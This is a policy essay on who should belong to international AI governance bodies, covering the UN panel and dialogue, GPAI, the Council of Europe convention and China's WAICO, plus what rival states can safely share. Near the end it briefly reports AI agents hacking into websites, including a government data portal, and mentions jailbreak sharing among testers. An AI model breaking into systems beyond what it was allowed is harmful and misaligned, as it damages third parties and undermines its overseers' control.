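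The best-known evidence that clubs leave out most governments comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of a United Nations advisory body that Guterres had appointed. The report examined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration. The seven G7 countries were parties to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were parties to none.

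The advisers' choice of initiatives made the exclusion look somewhat larger than it was. They left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, all adopted by bodies with nearly universal membership. Counting countries also gives Tuvalu as much weight as India. Roughly two thirds of the world's people live in the G20's members, so most people in 2024 lived in a country that belonged to at least one of the seven initiatives. But endorsing the G20's general principles gave India no part in drafting the G7's code for developers.

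In July 2026 the United Nations panel still counted 118 countries as not engaged in major discussions on AI governance, citing a 2025 report by the UN's trade and development body. Yet 163 countries sent delegations to the UN's global dialogue in Geneva that same month, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In 2024, only 75 of the UN's 193 members were parties to any of the sampled initiatives, which left out the other 118. If all 163 delegations came from UN members, at least 88 of them came from those 118 countries. These countries now take part in a major discussion, though that is much less than having a say in rules.

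A defender of clubs can point to results. If ten governments can stop AI models from helping terrorists, everyone else is safer, and few people abroad would want them to wait for a vote at the United Nations. This argument is persuasive in an emergency, or for a rule that no government could reasonably oppose.

It is less persuasive when the members have to choose which dangers to deal with. A group of rich countries might test models mainly in English, without meaning any harm to Kenyans, because no member had noticed the problem. Wider membership can improve results here as well as make the procedure fairer. But the members could get much of the same information by consulting Kenyan experts, so this argument supports listening to more countries rather than giving each one a vote.

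### Governments that do not speak for their people

The case for wide membership is weakest where it assumes that people have a say through their governments. Buchanan and Keohane object that many governments are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' rights. They argue that such governments lack legitimacy themselves, so their consent cannot make an international body legitimate. If this is right, the number of governments in a body is weak evidence of its right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane would instead require the continuing consent of democratic states, along with other conditions such as respect for basic human rights.

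Even governments taken together may want something different from the people they speak for. The organisers of the UN dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions before it began (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity as the top priority, while most other groups put safety first. The people who wrote in were not a representative sample of any population, and a poor country's government may have good reasons to want computers and training before safety rules. But the gap suggests that giving every government a seat would not by itself ensure that every view is heard.

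The best argument for admitting an unelected government is that its citizens are as exposed to a dangerous model as anyone else. Excluding their government removes the only channel through which anyone might defend their interests, without providing another. An authoritarian government can represent some of those interests tolerably well, such as avoiding an epidemic, but it is a much worse guide to what its citizens want on surveillance or censorship.

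The objection also proves less than its supporters usually need. Even if China's consent adds nothing to a body's right to rule, it doesn't follow that a body of democracies has the right to rule people in China, who did not elect those governments either. Somebody would also have to decide which governments count as representative, which leads to values tests for admission. The practical reasons for including China would still apply.

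A critic could answer that unrepresentative members may do harm, for example by using a majority to approve practices that their own citizens would reject.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), the Swedish political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that AI governance should not be judged only by its outcomes. They hold that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum in how rules are made, and conclude that much of existing global AI governance falls short of this. By that standard, neither a club of rich democracies nor a universal assembly of governments would automatically be legitimate. The club would exclude most of the world from making the rules, and some governments in the assembly would have no democratic authority from their own people.

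### What surveys and experiments have found

Philosophical arguments cannot settle whether people trust a body more when it has more members. Researchers test this by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of an organisation and comparing how much the groups say they trust it.

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), by the political scientists Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg, reports an experiment on how an organisation's qualities affect whether people see it as legitimate. The experiment covered four countries in different regions of the world, and organisations that dealt with the economy, security and the climate. It varied whether respondents heard about democratic, technocratic or fair qualities, and whether those qualities belonged to an organisation's procedures or to its performance. Both procedure and performance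 affected how legitimate people thought the organisations were.

Dellmuth and Tallberg (2022) instead asked each respondent to judge invented organisations with randomly mixed features, including their authority. They ran the study online in May 2019 with nationally representative samples in Germany and the United States.

Both experiments concern how an organisation works, not which states belong to it. They are relevant to membership only if people see a long list of members as a sign of fair procedure, which is a plausible but additional assumption.

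The make-up of a smaller group can matter to the public. In *Descriptive Legitimacy and International Organizations*, Chow and Han asked Americans about a fact-finding team sponsored by the UN's refugee agency to investigate US refugee policy after the 2018 crisis on the Mexican border. Respondents generally considered a racially and gender-balanced team the most legitimate. The finding is relevant to a UN panel of forty named experts, though the respondents were all Americans judging an inquiry into their own country.

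The closest evidence on the number of members comes from climate policy. In *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013), Bechtel and Scheve asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between hypothetical climate agreements. Agreements with more participating countries were more popular, as were cheaper ones and those that shared the cost fairly. But people can support an agreement without believing it has the right to bind them. Respondents may have preferred agreements with more countries only because they expected them to work better or cost their own country less.

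The opinions of officials, business leaders and other elites may matter more than the public's, because elites run these organisations and decide whether to use them. Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg (2021), in *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance*, surveyed 860 elites in several countries between 2017 and 2019 about three major organisations. Those who were satisfied with an organisation's democracy, effectiveness and fairness tended to consider it more legitimate. But this was a survey, not an experiment, so people who already approved of an organisation may have rated its qualities more generously.

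None of these studies covered an AI body or compared the same body with and without China. China's membership might well affect a body's legitimacy differently from country to country. It could reassure people in Pakistan but alarm people in Japan, for example, and an average across countries would hide that difference.

### How the UN chose its scientific panel

The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI have nearly universal backing. The General Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025, meaning that no government, including that of the United States, insisted on a vote.

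The negotiators disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the panel. According to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating its experts and a channel for governments to give it some guidance. The global North strongly opposed any such channel. Developing countries were mainly worried about representation and the global North about independence, and both concerns are reasonable for a body meant to be scientific and global.

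The selection method was a compromise. Under a June 2025 draft of the rules (United Nations, 2025), the secretary-general would hold an open call and recommend a closed list of forty people for the General Assembly to appoint. He was to look for outstanding expertise, a range of disciplines and a balance of regions and sexes, and to give due consideration to governments' nominations. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the forty came from more than 2,600 candidates, whom the UN's telecommunications, digital and cultural agencies had reviewed independently.

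The panel's forty members come from 37 countries, which leaves 156 UN member states with no national on it. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and eight members are from Africa. Bengio, who also led the scientific report that grew out of the Bletchley summit, co-chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

The General Assembly voted on the list of AI panel members on 12 February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. AP (2026) called the approval overwhelming, which is true among the states that voted, but the 117 in favour make up only about 61% of the UN's membership. Another 72 states neither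 voted nor formally abstained.

The American delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. It is hard to see how a panel that can only publish assessments threatens American sovereignty. A more plausible worry is that it will help build support for binding rules later.

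Ukraine's abstention shows a drawback of appointing forty people with one vote. Its delegate supported the panel but had serious reservations about Russia's nominee, citing the expert's links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and a possible conflict of interest. Ukraine could register this objection in the vote only by abstaining on the whole list.

Other delegates welcomed the panel for different reasons and disagreed about what would make it legitimate. Speaking for the European Union and several other countries, Cyprus said that independence would be essential to the panel's legitimacy. Britain asked the members to publish how they would write reports, use evidence and settle disagreements. China wanted capacity-building to be a core issue, and Iran wanted developing countries to have a voice.

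Wide support for the panel has not ended doubts about its independence. Its members have promised not to take instructions from any government, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report leaves open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The panel's secretariat received money or help in kind from Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund. This is a narrow donor base for a body that speaks to 193 states, though it does not prove that the donors influenced the panel.

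Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested balancing science and politics by letting a separate advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes. This would let objections appear in print without giving anyone a veto over the findings.

The panel also produced its first report only about three months after its first meeting, which gave the report less chance to earn other scientists' trust than a slower process would have. CFR notes that the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over an assessment, which leaves time for extensive review. AI changes too fast for an AI panel to take that long.

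### What the Geneva dialogue produced

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from business, civil society and research. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts attendance higher, at more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. The United States took part at working level. According to Tanner and colleagues, an adviser from the White House science office spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

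The main product was a summary by the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI holds great promise, but countries need the capacity to use it and not merely access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
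- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

It is hard to imagine a government objecting to any of the four areas of agreement. Civil-society groups had asked for much more. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a request for the summary to include bans on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI that increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The four areas contain no bans. The co-chairs would probably have lost some governments' agreement if they had included a ban on mass surveillance, so universal attendance here made a demanding text harder to achieve.

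The panel's report was more substantial. It warned that capabilities were improving faster than methods for managing their risks, and that most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess frontier models. Its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, and the members took this to rule out chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military.

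Opinions differ on whether any of this amounts to influence. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, saw a rare opportunity at a time when room for international cooperation was shrinking. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion later in July, in which participants were fairly positive. Some said that the panel's report had extended the UN's agenda beyond capacity-building into safety, and more than one considered the dialogue the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape the direction of AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without US-Chinese cooperation on specific problems.

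In the first months, neither the UN nor these observers reported any influence, in the sense of a government or developer doing something differently because of the panel or the dialogue. This is weak evidence against universal membership, because governments gave the two bodies no power to decide anything, and a small club with the same mandate might have achieved no more.

The panel's influence over frontier AI depends more on the American position than on the breadth of its membership. According to the panel, about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters is in the United States. A government that controls so much of the technology can reject the panel's legitimacy and still decide most of what happens to frontier AI, despite the 117 votes in the panel's favor. Those votes may matter more to countries without frontier developers, which can use the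 panel's findings when they write their own rules or bargain with foreign companies.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members until February 2029, but participants in the July discussion understood that the dialogue had a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Before extending the dialogue, governments would have to decide whether a universal forum without binding powers is still worth their time.

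## Shared values or an open door as the test for admission

Every UN member could send a delegation to the Geneva dialogue by right. The founders of a new body have to decide what an applicant must show, and most of the conditions they use for AI are versions of four tests.

A values test concerns a state's political principles, such as democracy or respect for human rights. A capability test concerns what the state can do in AI, such as whether it hosts frontier developers or runs an institute that can test their models. A test of promised conduct requires an applicant to accept specific duties, whatever its form of government. The loosest test admits any recognised state.

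Even the UN formally requires more than statehood for admission. Under Article 4 of its Charter, an applicant must be peace-loving and, in the organisation's judgement, able and willing to carry out the Charter's obligations. The Security Council must also recommend its admission. Cold War rivalry kept many applicants out for years, until the two sides agreed in December 1955 to let in sixteen states together.

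The tests give different answers for the same applicant:

| Applicant | Shared values | Capability | Promised conduct | Statehood alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, a democracy with no frontier developer | Passes | Fails | Passes if it accepts the duties | Passes |
| China, a one-party state with frontier developers and strict AI rules | Fails | Passes | Passes if it accepts the duties | Passes |
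| United States | Passes | Passes | Passes if it accepts the duties | Passes |
| Taiwan, a democracy that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips | Passes | Passes | Could accept duties, but few treaties are open to it | Fails in most bodies |

### Shared values and the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI began as a French and Canadian plan for an International Panel on AI. The French government's discussion draft, *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, would have committed participants to AI that is "human-centric and grounded in human rights". Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the partnership in June 2020. Guey and colleagues describe membership as in effect a declaration of political kinship, because the founding statement refers to the members' shared democratic values.

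A state can meet a condition like this either by being a democracy or by saying it supports democratic values. The founders seem to have accepted a statement of support as enough. Singapore was among them, and the same party has governed it since 1959.

In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's own work on AI. All 38 OECD countries became members, along with six others: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Sixteen countries joined through the merger without applying individually. The OECD had already examined many of them for general membership, but in doing so it considers a country's economic weight as well as whether it is like-minded. The merger therefore combined a values test with something closer to a capability test.

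The case for a values test is strongest when the rules are about politics. Governments that already accept limits on police surveillance can discuss how AI should change those limits, but a government that rejects them would dispute the purpose of the discussion. Members may also believe that admitting an abusive government would make it look respectable. And if Buchanan and Keohane are right that the consent of undemocratic governments confers no legitimacy, a body that excludes them loses no legitimacy by lacking their consent.

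A state's political principles are a poor guide to how it will handle dangerous models. Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris statement, which France, Germany and Japan signed, although all five would pass any plausible values test. Other governments can learn little from a country's elections about whether its laboratories keep model weights secure. A values test would admit a democracy with no safety rules and exclude an autocracy that enforced strict ones.

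Members can also change after they join. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. Keeping Russia in would have made the organisation's principles look empty. But because of the expulsion, Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights six months later, and people in Russia, whose rights the Council exists to defend, could no longer take complaints about new violations to the court in Strasbourg.

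### Promised conduct and the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention relies mainly on promises from its parties. They must ensure that their public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party can either apply the convention's duties directly or take other measures to the same end. Parties don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security.

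A state doesn't have to be European to join. The eleven non-member states that helped to draft the convention could sign it from the start, and several of them, including the United States, Israel, Canada and Japan, have done so. Other non-member states can join only after the convention is in force, and only if the Council's Committee of Ministers invites them with the unanimous consent of the parties. A single party could therefore keep out an applicant willing to accept every duty.

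The founders also kept a reference to values in the preamble, which refers to extending co-operation to other states that share the same values (Council of Europe, *Convenția-cadru a Consiliului Europei privind inteligența artificială și drepturile omului*, official Romanian translation). Preambles do not create entry conditions, but parties deciding whether to consent to an invitation would have good reason to cite this one.

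The duties are partly political, since parties commit to protecting democratic institutions and processes from misuse of AI. This clause is less of a barrier to China than it seems. China holds no competitive national elections, but its government calls its system a democracy and could sign the clause while applying its own definition.

Founders can avoid this problem by asking for promises that do not depend on a country's form of government, such as testing frontier models before release or reporting serious accidents. An autocracy with strict safety rules could then join a body on model safety without anyone pretending that it was a democracy, and the other members would get the conduct that matters to them.

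Governments can easily make promises that nobody checks. One that signs without much thought can join at once, while one whose legislature takes treaties seriously may stay outside for years. Some states would also give up almost nothing by promising to restrain frontier developers. Iceland, for example, has signed the convention but has no such developers. A body could fill up with such states and still have little effect on frontier AI.

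Founders can make the test harder by requiring applicants to show good conduct before they join. An applicant might have to publish a year of accident reports, for example, or let outside experts examine one of its laboratories. This would give members some evidence that the applicant will keep its promises, but it would also slow admission, and a government could behave well for a year just to get in. For a dangerous technology, those promises are probably worth little unless inspections continue after admission.

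### Capability

None of the three founding texts makes capability the condition of entry. Guey and colleagues classify only the OECD's AI principles as doing so, which is debatable because Egypt adheres to the principles and has no frontier developer. The network of AI safety institutes comes closer to requiring capability in practice, since a country needs some public office that can work on testing, but its first ten members included Kenya.

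The argument for a capability test is that a body meant to restrain frontier AI developers needs the states where those developers are based, while other states can add little. A small group can also bargain faster. On this view, the United States and China should agree on limits before anyone considers who else should join.

The test is hard to define, however. Suppose a state qualifies once its developers can train a model to a fixed level of performance. If the computing cost of doing so falls tenfold every two years, as in the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in four years, and dozens of countries might then qualify. If the founders instead measured capability against the leaders at the time, the group might never grow beyond two or three states.

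A capability test also gives a say only to countries that create a danger, even though others suffer from it. Worse, it gives governments that want a seat a reason to build what the body is trying to control. That incentive is probably weak in AI, because governments already have much stronger commercial and military reasons to build. It would matter more if members shared advanced technology with each other.

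### Statehood alone and the founding of WAICO

China chose open membership for WAICO. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese diplomat, said any willing government could join and expected the organisation to begin with technical and ethical guidelines. The idea for WAICO goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* reports that Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, together with a thirteen-point action plan.

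Preparations took a year. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Beijing again welcomed all parties in June 2026, at the launch of a white paper on global governance. At least one country hurried the last stage. Kazakhstan's government invited public comments on the draft agreement until 15 July, as Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* (2026) reports, and signed it the next day.

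RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists all 29 states that signed in Shanghai on 16 July, and Fudan University lists the eight that followed two weeks later.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
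| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

That makes 37, but by 12 August China's foreign minister Wang Yi was speaking of 38 founding states, according to *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), an analysis of the agreement for the newspaper Kommersant by Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist in AI policy. It is unclear which state is the 38th.

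Sytnik worked from the text of the agreement that Russia's foreign ministry published. The organisation is open to all states, and its work covers only civilian uses of AI. A state can also take part as an observer, as Bangladesh does. The agreement does not forbid members to join rival groups. Members are to settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, notes that Article 5 of the agreement provides for only two organs, a council and a secretariat. Each member has one vote in the council, but China hosts the headquarters and keeps the treaty records. Besides annual contributions, the organisation can accept money from governments, companies and individuals if the council approves. Sytnik points out that the agreement sets no limit on the share of funding that one donor may provide. A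 rich member could therefore gain influence over the organisation's work even though the agreement gives it no special rights.

The restriction to civilian AI makes open membership easier to defend. Governments would be much less willing to sit with every other state in a body that discussed military systems. But general-purpose models are hard to classify as civilian or military.

Although WAICO has no values test, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter, which include encouraging respect for human rights. Its members have signed up to that aim on paper, but no applicant has to show that it respects human rights.

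### Signatories, parties and entry into force

China and Russia have gone further than signing. On 6 November the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved ratification in a one-sentence decision, reprinted by Beijing Daily (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry's spokesman said this showed that China was sincere about advancing preparations for the organisation, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026). Russia's acceptance followed, as Vesti reported on 18 November.

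Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement enters into force, but that date fits the Russian decree better. Many Russian government decrees take effect once seven days have passed after the day of publication, which for a decree published on 18 November means the 26th. Earlier that month China was still describing the organisation as in preparation, and neither the Chinese ministry nor Vesti said when the treaty would take effect.

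The evidence doesn't establish that the agreement is in force. Of the 38 signatories, only China and Russia are known to have completed domestic approval, and the other 36 count only as signatories for now. Their delegates can still meet and plan, as they did at the first meeting in Beijing, because governments often prepare an organisation before its treaty takes effect.

### The case for the open door

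The argument for admitting any state, with no further test, starts from the fact that AI affects every country. Someone would have to apply a stricter test, and governments tend to judge their friends more kindly than their rivals. Since no neutral judge exists, the argument goes, the fair course is to admit every state and settle disagreements within the body. Guterres relied on AI's effect on every country when he called in Shanghai for every nation to have a seat.

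Singapore's easy entry to a partnership of democracies suggests that the point about biased judges is sound. But an open door removes a means of influence. WTO members obtained lower tariffs from China partly because they could withhold membership until it agreed. A body that admits every state can't ask for safer conduct in return for entry, and it can't refuse a government that wants to join in order to obstruct its work.

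A body open to all states still has to decide who can sign for each state, so admission remains political. Myanmar's armed forces overthrew an elected government in 2021, and for years afterwards the ousted government's ambassador kept the country's seat at the UN. Myanmar nevertheless signed the WAICO agreement with the other founders.

Taiwan is the hardest case for an open-door test. The test is supposed to admit everyone, but it would exclude Taiwan, because Beijing claims the island as part of China and most governments don't recognise it as a state. A body that wanted to track or control the supply of advanced chips would need Taiwan's cooperation more than that of almost any state on the founders' list.

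### Coding fifteen arrangements

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, the June 2026 draft by Guey and colleagues, is an attempt to test whether a body's entry rule goes together with its purpose. They took fifteen AI governance arrangements, from the EU's AI Act to the statement on AI by the BRICS group of emerging economies. For each one they recorded the entry rule and scored the founding text on several themes, giving each theme 0, 0.5 or 1 according to its emphasis. They then combined five of the themes in one index:

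orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means that a text stresses rights and safety, and a positive one that it stresses sovereignty and development. The EU's AI Act scores −2, the lowest possible, and WAICO scores +2. Averaging the published scores by entry rule gives this pattern:

| Entry rule | Arrangements | Average orientation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
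| Shared values | 4 | −1.25 | −1.5 to −1 |
| Capability | 1 | −1 | – |
| Regional | 3 | −0.2 | −2 to +1.5 |
| Other clubs | 3 | +0.2 | −1 to +2 |
| Open to all | 4 | +1.1 | 0 to +2 |

All four bodies with a values test lean towards rights and safety, while none of the four open ones do. The study also found that none of the eight Western-led arrangements made development a central aim, while six of the other seven did. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing body to combine universal membership, no values test and a development-first agenda.

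Because the formula adds three themes and subtracts two, a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1 and appear to slightly favour sovereignty and development. "Openness" may also contribute to the result, since a body that admits everyone is likely to use the word in its founding text.

The claim that WAICO's position was empty is less secure than the broad pattern. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is open to all states, has the highest score for development and has an orientation of +1. China's 2023 initiative, which the study counts as WAICO's only neighbour, has an orientation of +1.5. One small change in the scoring of one theme would close that half-point gap. Guey and colleagues justify separating the two by pointing to UNESCO's firm grounding in human rights, which is a reasonable distinction but a matter of judgement.

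That makes the lack of reliability testing important. Normally a second person would score the texts independently, and the researchers would report how often the two agreed. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't done this, and have released their data so that others can. They also scored WAICO from announcements but several of its rivals from negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific. The gap between WAICO and the values-tested bodies is at least three points, so it would remain even if scorers disagreed a good deal.

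### Three predictions and the actual list

Guey and colleagues made three predictions before the signing. The first was that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries largely absent from the Western-led bodies. The list of signatories confirms this. No G7, EU or OECD country signed, and roughly three quarters of the 37 named signatories were among the 118 countries that the UN's advisers found were in none of the seven leading initiatives. The main exceptions are large countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which belong to the G20.

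The second prediction, that the founding agreement would contain no political condition for entry, was also correct. It was a safe prediction, since Chinese officials had been promising this for a year. The first was not very risky either, because the draft mentions press reports about which regions China had invited states from.

The third was that few of WAICO's members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI. Of the 37, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia do. "Little overlap" is vague, but we can roughly compare it with chance. The partnership includes 44 of the world's roughly 193 states, so 37 states picked at random would include about eight of its members. Three is well below that, and the unnamed 38th signatory could raise the count only to four.

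The three governments had accepted the partnership's language about democratic values and saw no difficulty in joining a body that requires no commitment to such values. Georgia similarly signed both the Council of Europe convention and the WAICO agreement. Although the entry rules differ sharply, these governments evidently didn't see joining as choosing a side.

The predictions don't show why states joined. WAICO has no values test, but it also promises training and access to technology, and China hosts it. A poor democracy might sign for the training without caring about the entry rule. Separating these causes would require comparing WAICO with a body that offered the same benefits but had a values test, or with an open body that offered none of them.

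### How broad an open door turns out to be

Despite its open door, WAICO so far has a smaller membership than the partnership, which applies a values test. WAICO has 38 signatories, about a fifth of the UN's members, compared with the partnership's 44. On recent estimates, the two are nearly equal in population, each covering about two fifths of the world's people, with China accounting for much of WAICO's total and India for much of the partnership's.

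The scores that Guey and colleagues assign obscure this, because they give WAICO the maximum of 1 for breadth and the partnership 0.5. Before the signing, they could measure only who was allowed to join. Who actually joins depends on other things, such as the host, the expected benefits and the likely reaction of allies.

The comparison is a little unfair to WAICO, which is only months old, while the partnership took four years and a merger to grow from fifteen members to 44. More states may sign, and China is still inviting them. Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026) cites an October report by the Brussels outlet Rapporteur that Beijing had asked the European Commission to join. It is unclear how the EU, which is not a state, would fit into an organisation of states.

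Still, many governments had the chance to sign and didn't. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended that week's conference in Shanghai, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). By Sytnik's count, only seven of the eleven BRICS members had joined, and India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had not. These governments deal closely with China in other fields, so hostility to Beijing is unlikely to explain every absence.

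The UN dialogue was equally open and drew delegations from 163 countries, including the United States. Attending a two-day meeting is a much smaller commitment than joining an organisation, but the host probably mattered too, because a government could go to Geneva without seeming to endorse another government's leadership in AI.

How much the missing states matter depends on what WAICO does. For training officials in countries that want help, 38 members are plenty, and Japan's absence does no harm. *Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that the organisation could shape how countries apply AI even without formal authority. That seems possible if many members adopt the same technical standards along with the equipment.

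Magliveras suggests that WAICO might adopt binding principles without a new treaty, and that the UN might then include WAICO, as an organisation, in its deliberations. WAICO's members would be entitled to make such rules for themselves. But a state that declines an invitation to join has not consented to the rules, so an open door wouldn't give WAICO a right to make rules for the four fifths of UN members outside it. The rules also wouldn't reach the American companies that build many of the most capable models.

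## What can be shared with a rival inside the same body

Some governments would object to China joining an AI body, whatever membership test it passed, because they worry that Chinese officials might learn things there that could help China build stronger AI systems or attack other countries' systems. A similar concern probably helped keep Chinese officials out of the discussion of model testing in 2023.

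### The security objection

The objection holds only if the body exchanges information that a rival couldn't easily get elsewhere, and the harm from the rival having it outweighs what everyone gains from sharing it. Much AI safety research fails the first condition because scientists publish it online, where China can read it whether or not it is a member. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since 2017.

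Xi made a broader complaint in Shanghai in July 2026, when he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI, according to AP's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, since American restrictions keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. The complaint is fair if officials treat the definition of an AI accident as no less sensitive than a model's weights, but it is much weaker against a government that shares the definition and protects the weights.

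### What a body might exchange

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts the information held by the British and American AI safety institutes by whether it contains company secrets and whether a leak would advance dangerous capabilities or threaten national security. She would share testing standards and definitions of incidents by default, and decide case by case on detailed test methods and most test results. She would keep access to unreleased models and companies' reports of cyber-attacks on themselves out of the wider network, though two trusted allies might still share them with each other.

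Thurnherr was writing about a network of friendly governments, so the limits for a rival would have to be at least as strict. She mostly considers how sharing information could harm the country that shares it, but when a rival builds frontier models, the risks of withholding information from it also matter. The ratings below are rough judgements of both kinds of risk.

| What members exchange | Help to a rival | Danger of withholding it |
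|---|---|---|
| Notice of a serious AI incident | Little | Others repeat the accident or mistake it for an attack |
| Full account of how an attacker got in | Great, until developers fix the weakness | Other developers keep the same weakness |
| General test methods | Little | Governments can't compare results |
| Ways of drawing out dangerous abilities | Considerable | Testers may pass a dangerous model as safe |
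| Summary of test results | Some | Governments misjudge how near a danger is |
| Access to an unreleased model | Great | Small, if its home government tests it well |
| General security standards | Little | Thieves get a dangerous model from the least secure developer |
| Details of one company's defences | Great | Small |

The case for sharing is strongest for incident notices. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its AI agents, which carry out tasks online without step-by-step instructions, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A notice could give the time, the target and the steps taken to stop the agent, without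 explaining how the agent broke in. The other government might still not believe it. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for such warnings, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Test methods are harder to classify, because testers often need to get the best performance a model can give, and the techniques they use can also help a developer improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and which some developers now build into their models. A method for testing whether a model can help design a pathogen could also show a malicious user how to get that help.

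Test results can also be useful to a competitor. Thurnherr points out that leaked results might draw a rival's attention to a line of research it had thought unpromising. Telling another government in summary that a model is dangerously good at hacking reveals less than sharing a record of the tasks the model completed, and the summary may be all that government needs to prepare its defences.

Institutions that test models already limit what they pass on. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, recommends openness by default but suggests sending jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) securely to the model's developer or to government institutes in the international network instead of making them public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, an industry proposal, divides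 biosafety test information into what the public may see, what only trusted experts may see, and what should stay private.

These rules suggest a useful kind of exchange, though they were not written with China's membership in mind. If a British tester finds a jailbreak in a Chinese model, telling the Chinese developer could make the model safer for everyone, and the developer would not have to join an international body to receive the warning. But the same jailbreak may also work on British or American models, so the tester might want to warn those developers first.

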